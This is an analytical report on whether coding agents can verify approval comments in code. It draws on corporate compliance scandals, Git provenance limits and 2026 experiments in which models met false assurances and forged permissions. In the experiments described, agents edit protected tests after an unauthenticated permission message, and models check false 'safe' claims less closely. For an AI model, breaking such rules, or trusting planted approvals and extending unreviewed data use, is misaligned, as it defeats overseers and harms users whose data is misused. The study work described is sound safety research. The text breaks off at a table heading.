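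Uber answered that the programme denied rides to people who violated its terms of service, such as people who wanted to harm drivers, competitors trying to disrupt its operations, and opponents who worked with officials on secret stings. Within a week it announced that it would ban employees from using the tool against local regulators. Officials in Portland, Oregon, later found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts there in December 2014 and denied 29 ride requests from city enforcement officers. Uber said it had used the tool very sparingly in Portland, and only before the city authorised its service. In May 2017 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation.

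If the newspaper was right, people with the authority to approve the tool did so. It is harder to tell what they approved, because Uber did not publish the lawyers' advice. Protecting drivers from violent passengers is a legitimate reason to block accounts, and a lawyer could reasonably have approved a tool for that. The same code would work against inspectors, with only the list of tagged accounts changed. An agent reading the function would see that it treated some users differently, but it would need the list to judge whether the use was defensible. That list would be in the production data, like the source tags on Facebook's phone numbers.

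The lawyers may also have known about the inspectors and approved the tool anyway. The approval would then have covered the use, and the dispute would be about whether their judgement was sound. An investigation does not prove them wrong, but a company lawyer's approval is only the company's view of the law and does not bind a regulator or a court.

### Volkswagen's undisclosed software

The Volkswagen case involves government approvals. Carmakers need a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a model. In the application, they must describe and justify every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design, including software, that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The rules prohibit "defeat devices", which make the controls less effective in normal driving, but allow exceptions,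 for example when the adjustment is needed to protect the engine from damage.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in nearly half a million diesel cars that detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems, then admitted the deception, and pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017.

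The EPA had issued Volkswagen's certificates, but they applied only to cars built as the applications described, and the EPA alleged that these cars were different. The approval therefore did not cover their software. Nobody could have discovered that from the certificate or the code alone, because it required comparing the code with the application.

Volkswagen's software would have been illegal even if the company had disclosed it, because a switch designed to detect a test and cheat on it fits none of the exceptions. An agent that understood the code and the rule could have recognised the problem without seeing any paperwork. The Fiat Chrysler case is a better example of how legality can depend on disclosure. In January 2017 the EPA accused the company of failing to disclose at least eight pieces of emission-control software in about 104,000 vehicles. The EPA was still investigating whether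 they were defeat devices, but leaving them out of the application was itself a violation. Fiat Chrysler denied wrongdoing at the time, but its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022.

Whether the same engine software was lawful could thus depend on whether the car's maker had disclosed and justified it. An agent that finds code for reducing emission controls in cold weather can describe what the code does and ask whether the company has disclosed it, but has no basis for calling it lawful until someone produces the application.

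The names in the software would not have helped either. Contag and colleagues analysed it in *How They Did It* (2017) and found that the technical documentation described Volkswagen's test detection as a function for controlling engine noise. An agent that relied on that description would have misunderstood code it could otherwise have analysed correctly.

### Robodebt's missing legal warning

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared that with the income the person had reported. But the law based payments on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If that person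 had correctly claimed benefits in the second half, the software would calculate a debt that did not exist.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was not consistent with the law. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 indicated that the government would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards indicated that it would not. The commission found that this misled Cabinet, and that Morrison allowed it by failing to ask why the position had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him and said he had relied on his department's advice.

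A second warning in 2018 had little effect. Clayton Utz, an outside law firm, gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million.

The Cabinet paper was a genuine official document about the scheme that the government went on to run, so it would pass the tests of existence, authenticity and coverage, but its statement about the law was wrong. An agent given only that paper would have been more confident than an agent given nothing, with less reason to be. It would have needed access to another department's legal files to find the contrary advice, and it would have had to take a document marked "draft" seriously.

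An agent could still have raised a useful question about Robodebt because the social security legislation was public. If it had read the legislation alongside the code, it could have noticed that the law required income to be assessed by the fortnight, while the code used annual figures. That mismatch would have been a good reason to ask for the legal advice before making the software faster, though it would not have given the agent the authority to declare the scheme unlawful.

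### Why the cases cannot show how often approvals fail

All these cases became public because something went wrong. A leaked note, a data scandal, a newspaper investigation, an emissions discrepancy and a public inquiry each gave outsiders a reason to look. When a privacy lawyer reviews a proposal carefully and gives sound advice that the engineers follow, there is usually no lawsuit and nothing to report. An agent therefore can't use these cases to estimate, even roughly, how often approvals are unreliable.

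They also over-represent large organisations and serious disputes. A small company's mistaken approval might affect a few hundred people and never attract a regulator's attention. Investigators also know how a scandal ended, so a warning that looked routine in 2014 can seem decisive in a report written in 2023.

To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to check a random sample of approvals, including the uneventful ones, against the code each was supposed to cover. The outside assessors at Facebook and X have probably come closest, because they sample and test controls. But they test whether a programme works as a whole, and their published findings are heavily redacted.

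## What can be established from inside a repository

A coding agent that reads "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821" has the function, the comment and the change history, but no random sample of approvals to judge it by. Suppose the company uses Git for version control and this hypothetical history contains two relevant commits. In March 2021 an engineer wrote the function, which then took phone numbers from a table of marketing sign-ups, and added the comment. In June 2023 a second engineer switched the function to a general table of contact details and did not change the comment.

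### Searching for the ticket

The agent would start by searching for "PRIV-4821" in the current files, the other branches and the commit messages, including text that developers have since deleted. If the number appears only in the comment, the agent has learned almost nothing. If it also appears in the March 2021 commit message, the two records match, but the same engineer probably wrote both.

Neighbouring tickets may be more informative. If other commits from early 2021 mention PRIV-4790 and PRIV-4835, the company evidently had a series of privacy tickets, and the number in the comment fits its date. If ticket numbers were still below PRIV-3000 by then, somebody probably mistyped the number or made it up. If the same reference appears above a dozen other functions, one review may have covered a whole feature, or engineers may have copied the comment along with the code.

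None of this shows that the ticket exists. Following the link may not show whether it does, because some systems return the same "not found" page for private and missing items. An agent that gets this page should report that it could not open the ticket, rather than that there is no ticket.

### Whose name is on the comment

Git can show the agent the name, email address and date recorded for the last change to each line of the comment, but these are whatever the committer's computer supplied. According to Git's configuration manual, the user.name and user.email settings determine a commit's author and committer, and other variables can override them. Hamano (2020), Git's maintainer, endorsed a sentence for the manual stating that the name "has no effect on authentication".

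Most author names on commits are genuine, because most developers have no reason to fake them. Some names still don't identify a person. Mockus (2026), in *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code*, tried to match about 107 million author names to real people, and found shared accounts, placeholder addresses and citations of French laws in the author field. A few names are faked to cause harm. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, recall that in 2021 attackers added malicious commits to PHP's source code under the names of legitimate developers. GitHub can make such a fake more convincing, because it links a commit to whichever account has the matching email address.

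Inside a company, developers usually have to log in before uploading code, so the server may have a reliable record of which account uploaded the comment, but that record is not in the repository. Even a reliable name would only identify the person who typed the comment, who was probably an engineer, and would not show who approved the function or whether anybody did.

### Dates and rewritten histories

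Every commit has two dates. As *The Sound of Silence* (2020) explains, the author date is when a developer originally made the change, and the commit date is when someone applied it to the repository. A developer can set both. Git's manual describes a commit option for setting the date, and Git's *Date Formats* lists the ways to write one. The history of the Go programming language opens with a commit dated 1972, decades before Git existed. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) interprets this commit as a tribute to the computer scientist Brian Kernighan.

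Dates also change without any intent to mislead. Developers often "rebase" their work, re-applying a series of commits on top of newer code. According to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), this alters the timestamps of all the commits involved. An agent that compared the date on the comment with the closing date of a ticket could easily be using the date of a rebase rather than the date the comment was written.

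The order of commits is more reliable than their dates. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifiers of the commits before it, so nobody can create a commit before the one it builds on. In the example, the agent can be confident that the switch to the general table came after the comment in this version of the history.

An earlier version of a record may be missing, however, because developers can rewrite a repository's history. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories and found that developers had rewritten published history in 1.22 million of them, or about 1.1%. The share was 3.3% among repositories with at least 1,000 stars. These figures are probably too low, because the method could detect a rewrite only if the archive had saved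 a copy beforehand. Much of the rewriting was routine tidying of pull requests, but about 11% of the alterations were on main branches.

Licence files are the closest thing in that study to a compliance record. Developers had retroactively altered them on the main branches of 32,169 repositories. Where the licences before and after could be identified, 79% of the alterations were minor, such as a new version number or copyright holder, and 14% replaced the licence completely. An agent with only a fresh copy of the repository can't detect any of this, because the old commits are no longer there. It would need an older copy, and a public archive won't have a company's private code.

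### What a signed commit adds

A developer can sign a commit with a private key, a secret number stored on a computer or security device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. Anyone can easily enter someone else's name in Git, but forging a signature without the private key is not practical. If the March 2021 commit has a valid signature from the engineer's key, the agent can be fairly sure that the engineer added the comment.

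Most public commits are unsigned. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion public commits, but many of the signatures came from a platform rather than a person. GitHub uses its own key to sign changes made through its website, and that key appears on commits by more than 30 million authors. Only 0.74% of all authors had used what seemed to be a personal key. Sharma and Kancherla excluded website edits and bots, and found that about 10% of commits in 60 popular repositories were verified, with 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine-learning projects.

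Even a personal key can have two users. Mockus examined about 32,000 keys that two apparently different authors had used, and concluded that two people really were sharing the key in 72% of cases.

GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that the "Verified" badge on a signed commit stays in place after the developer leaves the organisation or someone revokes the key. Merging a pull request with GitHub's rebase option creates new commits without verified signatures, so a missing badge is no reason for suspicion. GitHub also stores the time it verified each signature, which the committer can't edit. An agent with access to GitHub's records could use that time to show that the comment existed by then.

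If the privacy lawyer had signed the March 2021 commit herself, her signature would be much better evidence than an engineer's, but the key would not show what her job was or whether the company had authorised her to approve advertising uses. The signature would identify the contents of the whole repository at that commit, but not which parts she had read. It would not cover the June 2023 change, and her judgement could be mistaken even if the signature were valid. Developers of signed review attestations, which state who reviewed which version, are trying to address some of these limits.

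### Comparing the approved code with the current code

The agent can do the most on coverage. It can compare the March 2021 version of the function with the current one and see that the source of the phone numbers changed. It can then trace the phone field back from the function to the table, and from the table to every piece of code that writes to it. In the example, it would find the marketing sign-up form and the two-factor login screen.

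When the engineer added the comment, the function could not reach the security numbers, but now it can. A person might need an afternoon to work this out, and few engineers would spend that long on it before a routine speed-up.

An approval may still cover the current code. The second engineer may have obtained a new one without mentioning it, or PRIV-4821 may have covered all contact details from the start. The trace may also be incomplete. Another team's software, in a repository the agent can't see, could load numbers into the table every night.

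The function's own history will not always show the change. If the company had merged the two tables in 2023, the function's code might have stayed the same. The agent therefore has to check the history of both the lines below the comment and whatever the function depends on, including its configuration.

It can also be hard to tell which version a reviewer looked at. Developers revise pull requests during review, sometimes by replacing the earlier commits (a force-push). Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History*, found that this can obscure which changes belong to which revision, and built a tool that separates them. If a lawyer approved the third revision and an engineer merged the fifth, an agent would need to see exactly what changed between them.

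Reviewers could make this check much easier by writing the commit's identifier in the ticket. Any change to the contents produces a different identifier, so the agent could compare the current function with the exact code the reviewer saw. A later rebase would complicate the comparison because it might remove the approved commit from the main history, but a company could keep the commit available by tagging it permanently.

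### Looking for a condition

The agent can also look for signs that the approval had a condition, such as a filter on where a number came from, a list of permitted countries, an expiry date or a test that mentions privacy. If the function skips every number that the table labels "two-factor", the agent can run it on made-up numbers with and without that label and see which ones it sends. It can repeat the test after its edit.

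This would show that the filter works on correctly labelled numbers and that the edit has not broken it. The agent would still not know whether the reviewer asked for the filter, whether she asked for anything else, or whether the labels on the real numbers are right. If the agent finds no filter, the reviewer may not have asked for one, someone may have removed it, or nobody may ever have built it. The change history could reveal a removal, but it can't distinguish between the other two cases.

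### Obstacles that better code analysis would not remove

Models are getting better at reading code, but several of these limits have little to do with that skill. The most basic limit is that the record is in another system. A company can give the agent access to that system, but it may have good reasons to withhold some of the material.

A coding agent will probably find the word "approved" in a repository far more often than the legal reasoning behind it. Legal privilege lets a company withhold its lawyers' confidential advice from courts and regulators, but sharing the advice too widely can forfeit that protection. Lawyers therefore have reason to keep their analysis out of a repository that thousands of employees can open. Facebook's lawyers have a further reason. Under the FTC's order, the company's assessor may not withhold documents from the agency on grounds of privilege, so any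 memo that Facebook chose to give the assessor could reach the FTC.

Some conditions of approval leave nothing in the code to inspect. A lawyer might approve the function only if the company first rewrites its login screen, trains the advertising team, or signs a new contract with the company that runs the audience matcher. The agent could test every line of the function and still not know whether the company had done any of these things.

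Approvals also become outdated as the code changes, and a coding agent speeds this up. If an agent makes ten small edits to a function in a week, each may be too minor to need a new review, but together they may produce code that no reviewer has considered. Somebody has to compare the current code with the approved version, not just with the version before the latest edit.

Other missing facts concern what users were told. In the Twitter case, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, the FTC did not think that a disclosure in the privacy policy overrode what Twitter told people when it asked for their phone numbers. In a joint statement published by the FTC (2022), two commissioners wrote that people who give a company information for security purposes reasonably expect the company to use it that way. On this view, a few sentences on a login screen can decide whether the function is lawful. The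 repository may contain the current wording and, in its history, older versions, but the wording a user saw may have depended on their language, the date and any experiments the company was running.

Compliance can also depend on contracts. The Facebook order does not treat a supplier as a third party if the supplier uses the data only for Facebook and at Facebook's direction. The code that sends the numbers could be identical whether or not the supplier has agreed to those limits. The order bars the advertising use of tagged security numbers either way, but the distinction affects several of the company's other duties. Jurisdiction raises a similar problem, because the function may handle a number from Berlin and one from Texas in the same way although different laws protect them.

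The production data would answer some of these questions, but the agent often shouldn't have it. The same order requires Facebook to limit access to tables of personal information to employees with a business need. An agent has little need for millions of real phone numbers to speed up a function, so a company that takes privacy seriously would probably keep the agent away from the labels it would need to check.

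### Why refuting an approval is easier than confirming it

Suppose the agent learns that the approval excluded security numbers. It can show that the code violates the approval by finding one working route from the two-factor login screen to the audience matcher. To confirm that the code complies, it would have to rule out every such route, including those through other repositories, manual imports and wrongly labelled data.

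The agent needs to know the terms of the approval before it can tell whether the code contradicts them. Even then, the route it found might be switched off in production, or a later approval might permit it. A contradiction is a strong reason to stop and ask, but not proof that the company broke the law.

It is easier to confirm that a record exists than to show that it doesn't. Opening PRIV-4821 would confirm that the ticket exists, but failing to find it could simply mean that the agent lacked permission or that the company had changed trackers. An agent can therefore readily discover that a real approval does not fit the code, but would struggle to establish that an approval never happened.

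This gives an agent reason to treat comments that restrict it differently from comments that reassure it. If the comment read "never send two-factor numbers from here", the agent could comply, because following a mistaken restriction usually does little harm. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, similarly calls for more caution towards unverified instructions that unlock behaviour than towards those that request more care. It also tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information, not as commands. This reasoning applies well to privacy comments, though Anthropic was not writing about them in particular.

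An outdated restriction can block lawful work for years, especially if every agent that reads it complies and none reports it. The agent should still follow the restriction and mention that it did.

### How much the comment is worth

An unverified approval comment is still some evidence, and its weight can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A use of data is unauthorised here if nobody with the authority to approve it has approved it in its present form. Suppose that 5% of functions like the phone-number one involve an unauthorised use, and that an approval comment appears on 60% of the authorised uses and 30% of the unauthorised ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

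Out of 1,000 such functions, 950 would be authorised and 50 unauthorised. Comments would appear on 570 of the authorised ones and 15 of the unauthorised ones. The chance that a function with a comment is unauthorised is therefore:

15 / (15 + 570) ≈ 2.6%

When the comment is present, the risk that a function is unauthorised falls from 5% to 2.6%. Of the 415 functions without a comment, 35 would be unauthorised, or about 8.4%. A missing comment would therefore be a modest warning sign, though more than nine in ten of those functions would still be authorised.

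The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on how common comments are. If comments appeared on 6% of authorised uses and 3% of unauthorised ones, the risk would still be 2.6%. If they were equally common on both, they would provide no evidence of authorisation and the risk would stay at 5%. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand, comments would have to be about 53 times as common on authorised uses as on unauthorised ones.

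Approval comments could quite plausibly be about as common on unauthorised uses as on authorised ones. The function in the example started with a genuine approval, and a later change may have taken it outside what the lawyer approved. If most unauthorised uses arise this way, they will have inherited their comments from the authorised versions. If most instead came from engineers who skipped the review altogether, comments on them would probably be rare.

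What the agent finds in the code can easily matter more than the comment. Suppose that, among functions with a comment, the source of the data has changed since the comment was written in 40% of the unauthorised cases but only 2% of the authorised ones. Of the 585 functions with comments, about 6 unauthorised and 11 authorised ones would show such a change. If an agent found one, the chance that the function was unauthorised would be about one in three. These rates are also made up, but they show why the history is worth reading before deciding how far to trust the comment. Experiments would be needed to find out whether models weigh comments this way.

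By this calculation, an agent that trusted all 585 comments would help to extend 15 unauthorised uses, while refusing to work on any of those functions would hold up 570 legitimate ones. An agent that checked for a change of source would stop at about 17 functions and catch 6 of the 15 unauthorised uses. This is much better than trusting or refusing everything, but it still misses more than half.

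### "Human engineers cannot verify these records either"

An engineer with the same files would face the same limits, and probably wouldn't read the history as thoroughly. Many would see the comment, assume it was in order and keep working. It may seem unfair to hold an agent to a standard that human engineers don't meet.

An engineer checking a legal-review record has options that a coding agent usually lacks. She can message the person who wrote the comment or ask the privacy team. She may recognise the name on the commit as a lawyer's, or remember that the team that handled these tickets closed two years ago. Such knowledge is rarely in any file, so she can sometimes quickly answer questions that the agent could not answer from the repository.

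An engineer can also be held accountable for the result. The Linux kernel project relies on this accountability and bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review it and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the document shipped with Linux 7.0, after a 2025 meeting at which maintainers treated human accountability for every patch as non-negotiable. The rules deal with licensing and bugs, not privacy. Still, an engineer has more reason than an agent to ask about the use of phone numbers, because she could lose her job if they are misused.

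The difference is smaller if someone supervises the agent. Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and an agent could ask its user a precise question about the June 2023 change. That helps only if the user knows the answer or passes the question to someone who does. During an unattended overnight run, there may be nobody to reply.

The objection is a good reason not to require an agent to verify every approval before it touches the code, which no engineer could do either. But it does not justify reporting the function as approved. The kernel's instructions for bug reports contain a sensible alternative, which is to state explicitly what the tool could not build or test. For the phone-number function, the agent could complete the speed-up without changing which numbers the function sends, and add a note: "The comment cites PRIV-4821, which I could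 not access. Since June 2023, after the comment was written, this function has also received numbers from the two-factor login screen. Please confirm that the approval covers them." An engineer could forward that note to the privacy team as is.

### "Access to the ticket system solves the problem"

Companies can already connect agents to their ticket systems, which would let an agent confirm that PRIV-4821 exists and see which account closed it. That account is better evidence of identity than a name in Git because people have to log in to the tracker.

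An agent that reads only the status field can't tell why a ticket was marked "Closed". Teams close tickets when the reviewer approves the work, but also when the requester withdraws it, when it duplicates another ticket, or when nobody has touched it for six months. An "Approved" status is only as reliable as the rules about who may select it. In some trackers any member of the project can, including the engineer who wants to launch the product. The agent would need to know those rules, and whether the person who selected the status was allowed to approve advertising uses at the time.

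The field also doesn't show what the reviewer approved. That may be in the description, a questionnaire attached to the ticket or a meeting that nobody recorded, and any conditions may be far down in the comments. The function began to read from another table two years after the ticket closed, but a tracker normally wouldn't detect that, so the status would have stayed the same in June 2023. The status also doesn't show whether the lawyer was right.

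The full text of the ticket is much more useful than its status. If the description reads "phone numbers from the marketing sign-up form", it shows that the suspicious change from June 2023 made the code directly conflict with the use the engineer described to the reviewer.

The company should give agents read-only access to tickets. An agent that can edit tickets and has been told to finish its task could close PRIV-4821 itself, and the next agent to check the approval would conclude that it was valid.

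## Experiments on how models treat claims that something is safe or approved

No published experiment appears to test whether a coding agent accepts a legal sign-off, for example by giving agents a function with a comment like "Privacy review approved, see PRIV-4821", varying whether the approval was real and still applied, and recording what the agents did. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models looked for security flaws, or repaired software under rules about which files they could edit.

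Two recent studies address related questions. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a fintech startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts, and how this affected a review step that the company used as compliance evidence. This is relevant to whether a person actually gave an approval, but not to whether an agent would believe it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tests whether agents follow open-source projects' rules, including rules that reserve a step for a human.

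*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents, includes an episode closer to this case. Project notes said a registration step needed no approval, although it sent a secret access token to an additional address. The agent carried out the step because the address was on the local machine, and reported the problem in its final message. This was fairly sensible because the agent had considered where the token was going. But telling the user afterwards would be too late if an agent had sent real phone numbers to an outside company.

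### False assurances and false alarms

Companies often give a language model the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those results are wrong. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from a public collection of real security flaws, each made up of a vulnerable function and its developers' fixed version. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits, each to decide whether a function was vulnerable or safe.

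The researchers wrote their own analysis program so that they would know which notes were true. They then falsely told the model that the safety check was present in some vulnerable functions and missing from some fixed ones. The model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function. The researchers compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations, so any difference should come from the notes being false.

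Deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. The researchers later repeated the test on seven new models, and detection fell significantly in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. True notes added about two points to overall accuracy, which could easily be chance.

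Accuracy can hide part of this effect, because a false alarm cannot do much to a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P(safe, given a false assurance) − P(safe, given true notes)
- alarm shift = P(vulnerable, given a false alarm) − P(vulnerable, given true notes)
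- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For the seven new models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11. The alarm shift averaged −0.06, so false alarms made the models slightly more likely to call a function safe. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven. The researchers had specified this test before running these models, which makes the result more convincing than the similar one from their first four configurations.

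An approval comment is a kind of assurance. If the same pattern holds for legal claims, an agent would check "privacy review approved" less closely than "privacy review missing", even though a mistake about the approval is more likely to extend an unlawful use of data.

### Why the models missed false assurances

The models could often have caught the false assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 78 of 97 false alarms (80%) but only 23 of 83 false assurances (28%). When the researchers asked the same model only to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the gap in the audits therefore seems to come from the model checking assurances less often than alarms.

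Liu and Gao suggest that a model searches when told that something is missing but stops searching when told that it is present. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as training that makes models agreeable. Part of the gap may also exist because false assurances are harder to refute. A model can refute a false alarm by finding one check, but to refute a false assurance it has to rule out every check. In 57 pairs of fixed and vulnerable functions that the researchers could compare, the model refuted all the false claims about 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

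One model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances hardly affected its accuracy on the first set of functions but lowered it by 11 points on a later set. A company that tests its agent once and finds no effect could therefore be wrong to conclude that the agent is immune.

The models came from four Chinese developers, none from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and most ran with their reasoning mode turned off. They received one function at a time. A coding agent that can search the repository and run tests may catch more false claims, but it also reads many more comments and documents that could contain false claims.

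### Attempts to make the models more careful

Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to treat every note as unverified and to quote the relevant code before relying on it. Detection under false assurances rose by 11 points, but the increase was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of remedies they had tried. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82%, but on a fresh set of functions the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be chance.

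The benefit did not replicate, but a team that tested four warnings for its coding agent on a few dozen examples would probably have chosen this wording and believed the problem was solved.

Printing the actual line of code next to the note also did not help, even though the line contradicted the note. Removing all the assurances did not help either, and it lowered the model's detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

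Separating the checking from the audit worked better. One call to the model checks each claim against the code, and another audits the function, given a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 unseen pairs, with the hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without any loss when the notes were true. The increase for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not significant. In an earlier trial, showing the model the refuted claims had worked better than silently deleting them.

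A separate check roughly doubles the number of calls, which seems reasonable for code that handles personal data. For the phone-number function, the checking call could trace where the numbers come from before the agent starts the speed-up.

### Author names, task wording and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code identical and changed the information around it. They told eight models that the code's author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, worded the task in different ways, or reported the result of an earlier check. The code included 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions and more than 2,200 vulnerable Python and Java samples.

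The table shows some of the C and C++ results. Each number is the percentage of real flaws the model found when given the alarming version of the information, minus the percentage it found when given the reassuring version.

| Model | Author's security reputation | Stated consequences of a mistake | Earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable" | Passed or failed pre-merge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
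| LLaMA 4 | 13 | 36 | 9 | 10 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 18 | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17 | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 22 | 26 | 28 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 24 | 30 | −9 | 22 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | 21 | −9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | 14 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 |

The earlier verdicts most resemble an approval comment. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, the share of flaws it found was 12 points lower than with no earlier verdict. When it read only that the code had passed its pre-merge checks, the share was about 2 points lower. The word "approved" in a comment might therefore influence an agent more than a ticket number alone, though nobody has tested that.

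Not every model gives an approval extra weight. GPT 5.2 reacted in the opposite direction and found fewer flaws when told the code was vulnerable. The direction of Mistral Small 3's reaction depended on how the researchers reported the earlier result.

Even when the average gap is close to zero, the model can find different flaws depending on the supposed author. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 12 flaws only when the author was supposedly junior and 15 only when the author was supposedly senior. Some of these differences are probably random variation between runs, but judging by the average alone, the author's name would seem to make almost no difference.

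Task wording had the most consistent effect. All eight models found fewer flaws after a reminder that recognising safe code avoids delays than after a warning about security breaches. The reminder about delays reduced detection by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral request. People who use coding agents often stress speed, and the developer in the phone-number example asks only for speed. The wording of that request could plausibly matter as much as the comment above the function.

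None of this information made the models much better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. When alarming information led a model to flag more vulnerable functions, it also flagged more fixed ones, by almost exactly the same amount. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 called a vulnerable function unsafe only after reading that a security expert had written it. It identified the actual flaw in two of these cases, and its explanation was clearly wrong in five. Telling an agent to be suspicious of the phone-number function might likewise make it object without the right reason.

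These results seem to conflict with the asymmetry that Liu and Gao found, because here alarming and reassuring information often had effects of similar size. The results may differ because of what the models could look up. Liu and Gao gave the models specific claims about particular operations, while Shahriar and colleagues gave them a general verdict on the whole function. "Privacy review approved" is closer to a general verdict, since it does not direct the agent to any line that would confirm or refute it.

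### Misleading comments that had little effect

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested the kind of text most like the PRIV-4821 comment. He gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw, and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. Some of these comments cited a previous security review and a ticket number.

The comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 found 93% and 92%. Across the five commercial models, a model missed a flaw only when the comments were present in 14 cases, and found a flaw only when they were present in 13. Thornton also tried more elaborate false review records on 30 of the programs, and these did not measurably reduce detection either.

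This is good evidence that a false approval does not stop a strong model from detecting an obvious flaw. But the programs were synthetic and typically 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary static analysis tools could detect every flaw. The commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws when the code had no comments. Shahriar and colleagues used real functions that were much harder to judge. Only about half of the C and C++ functions that their models flagged as vulnerable were vulnerable, which is about what guessing would achieve on evenly balanced pairs.

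These results most likely differ because models rely more on surrounding claims when they are uncertain about the code. Shahriar and colleagues found some direct support for this. An explicit earlier verdict shifted detection by about 20 points for flaws that require reasoning about how a program behaves, but by about 13 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. A pattern in the code rarely makes it obvious whether a use of phone numbers is lawful, so an approval comment may influence models more in that case than it did in Thornton's experiment.

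There are other possible explanations. The studies tested different models, and Thornton's test could detect a drop of ten points but might have missed a drop of a few points. He also did not measure false alarms, so a model that called every program vulnerable could have scored very well. And his models had instructions to look for security flaws, whereas an agent asked to speed up a function may not be looking for legal problems.

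Thornton used the same comments for every model. Liu and Gao cite another 2026 study in which researchers kept refining the descriptions of code changes until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real flaws. A determined insider could therefore do more damage than Thornton's results suggest. His fixed comments are the better comparison for an ordinary approval that was accurate when an engineer wrote it but has since become outdated.

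The remedies he tested had mixed results. An instruction to distrust all comments reduced the newly missed flaws from 14 to 4, a better result than Liu and Gao got from instructions, but his code was much easier. Removing the comments lowered DeepSeek's detection from 93% to 89%, the same as its score on code that had never had any. Giving the models a static analysis tool's findings worked best, raising detection to about 97%. However, those findings pointed to real flaws, and Liu and Gao's experiment shows what can happen when a tool wrongly indicates that code is safe.

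### Agents that were told they had permission

The experiments so far asked models for a verdict, but Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents tools and observed what they did. She used seven software-repair tasks, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, so the agents could not finish a task without breaking a rule.

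In one condition, the agent also received an unauthenticated message claiming that a person in charge had permitted it to edit the test. In two others, it learned that another agent had edited the test and either received no penalty or had the edit blocked and reversed. Zhang ran the tasks in three setups: strict rules with limited tools, strict rules with full command-line access, and the original wording of the source benchmark with limited tools.

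The agents were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them edited a protected test in the 150 episodes without the permission message, but they made three such edits in the 52 episodes with it. Sol made two, in a set of seven episodes with strict rules and full tools. Gemini made the other, in a set of five episodes with the benchmark's wording, and restored the test on its next turn. Fable made none in 20 episodes with the message.

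The table shows how often each agent escalated the problem to a human.

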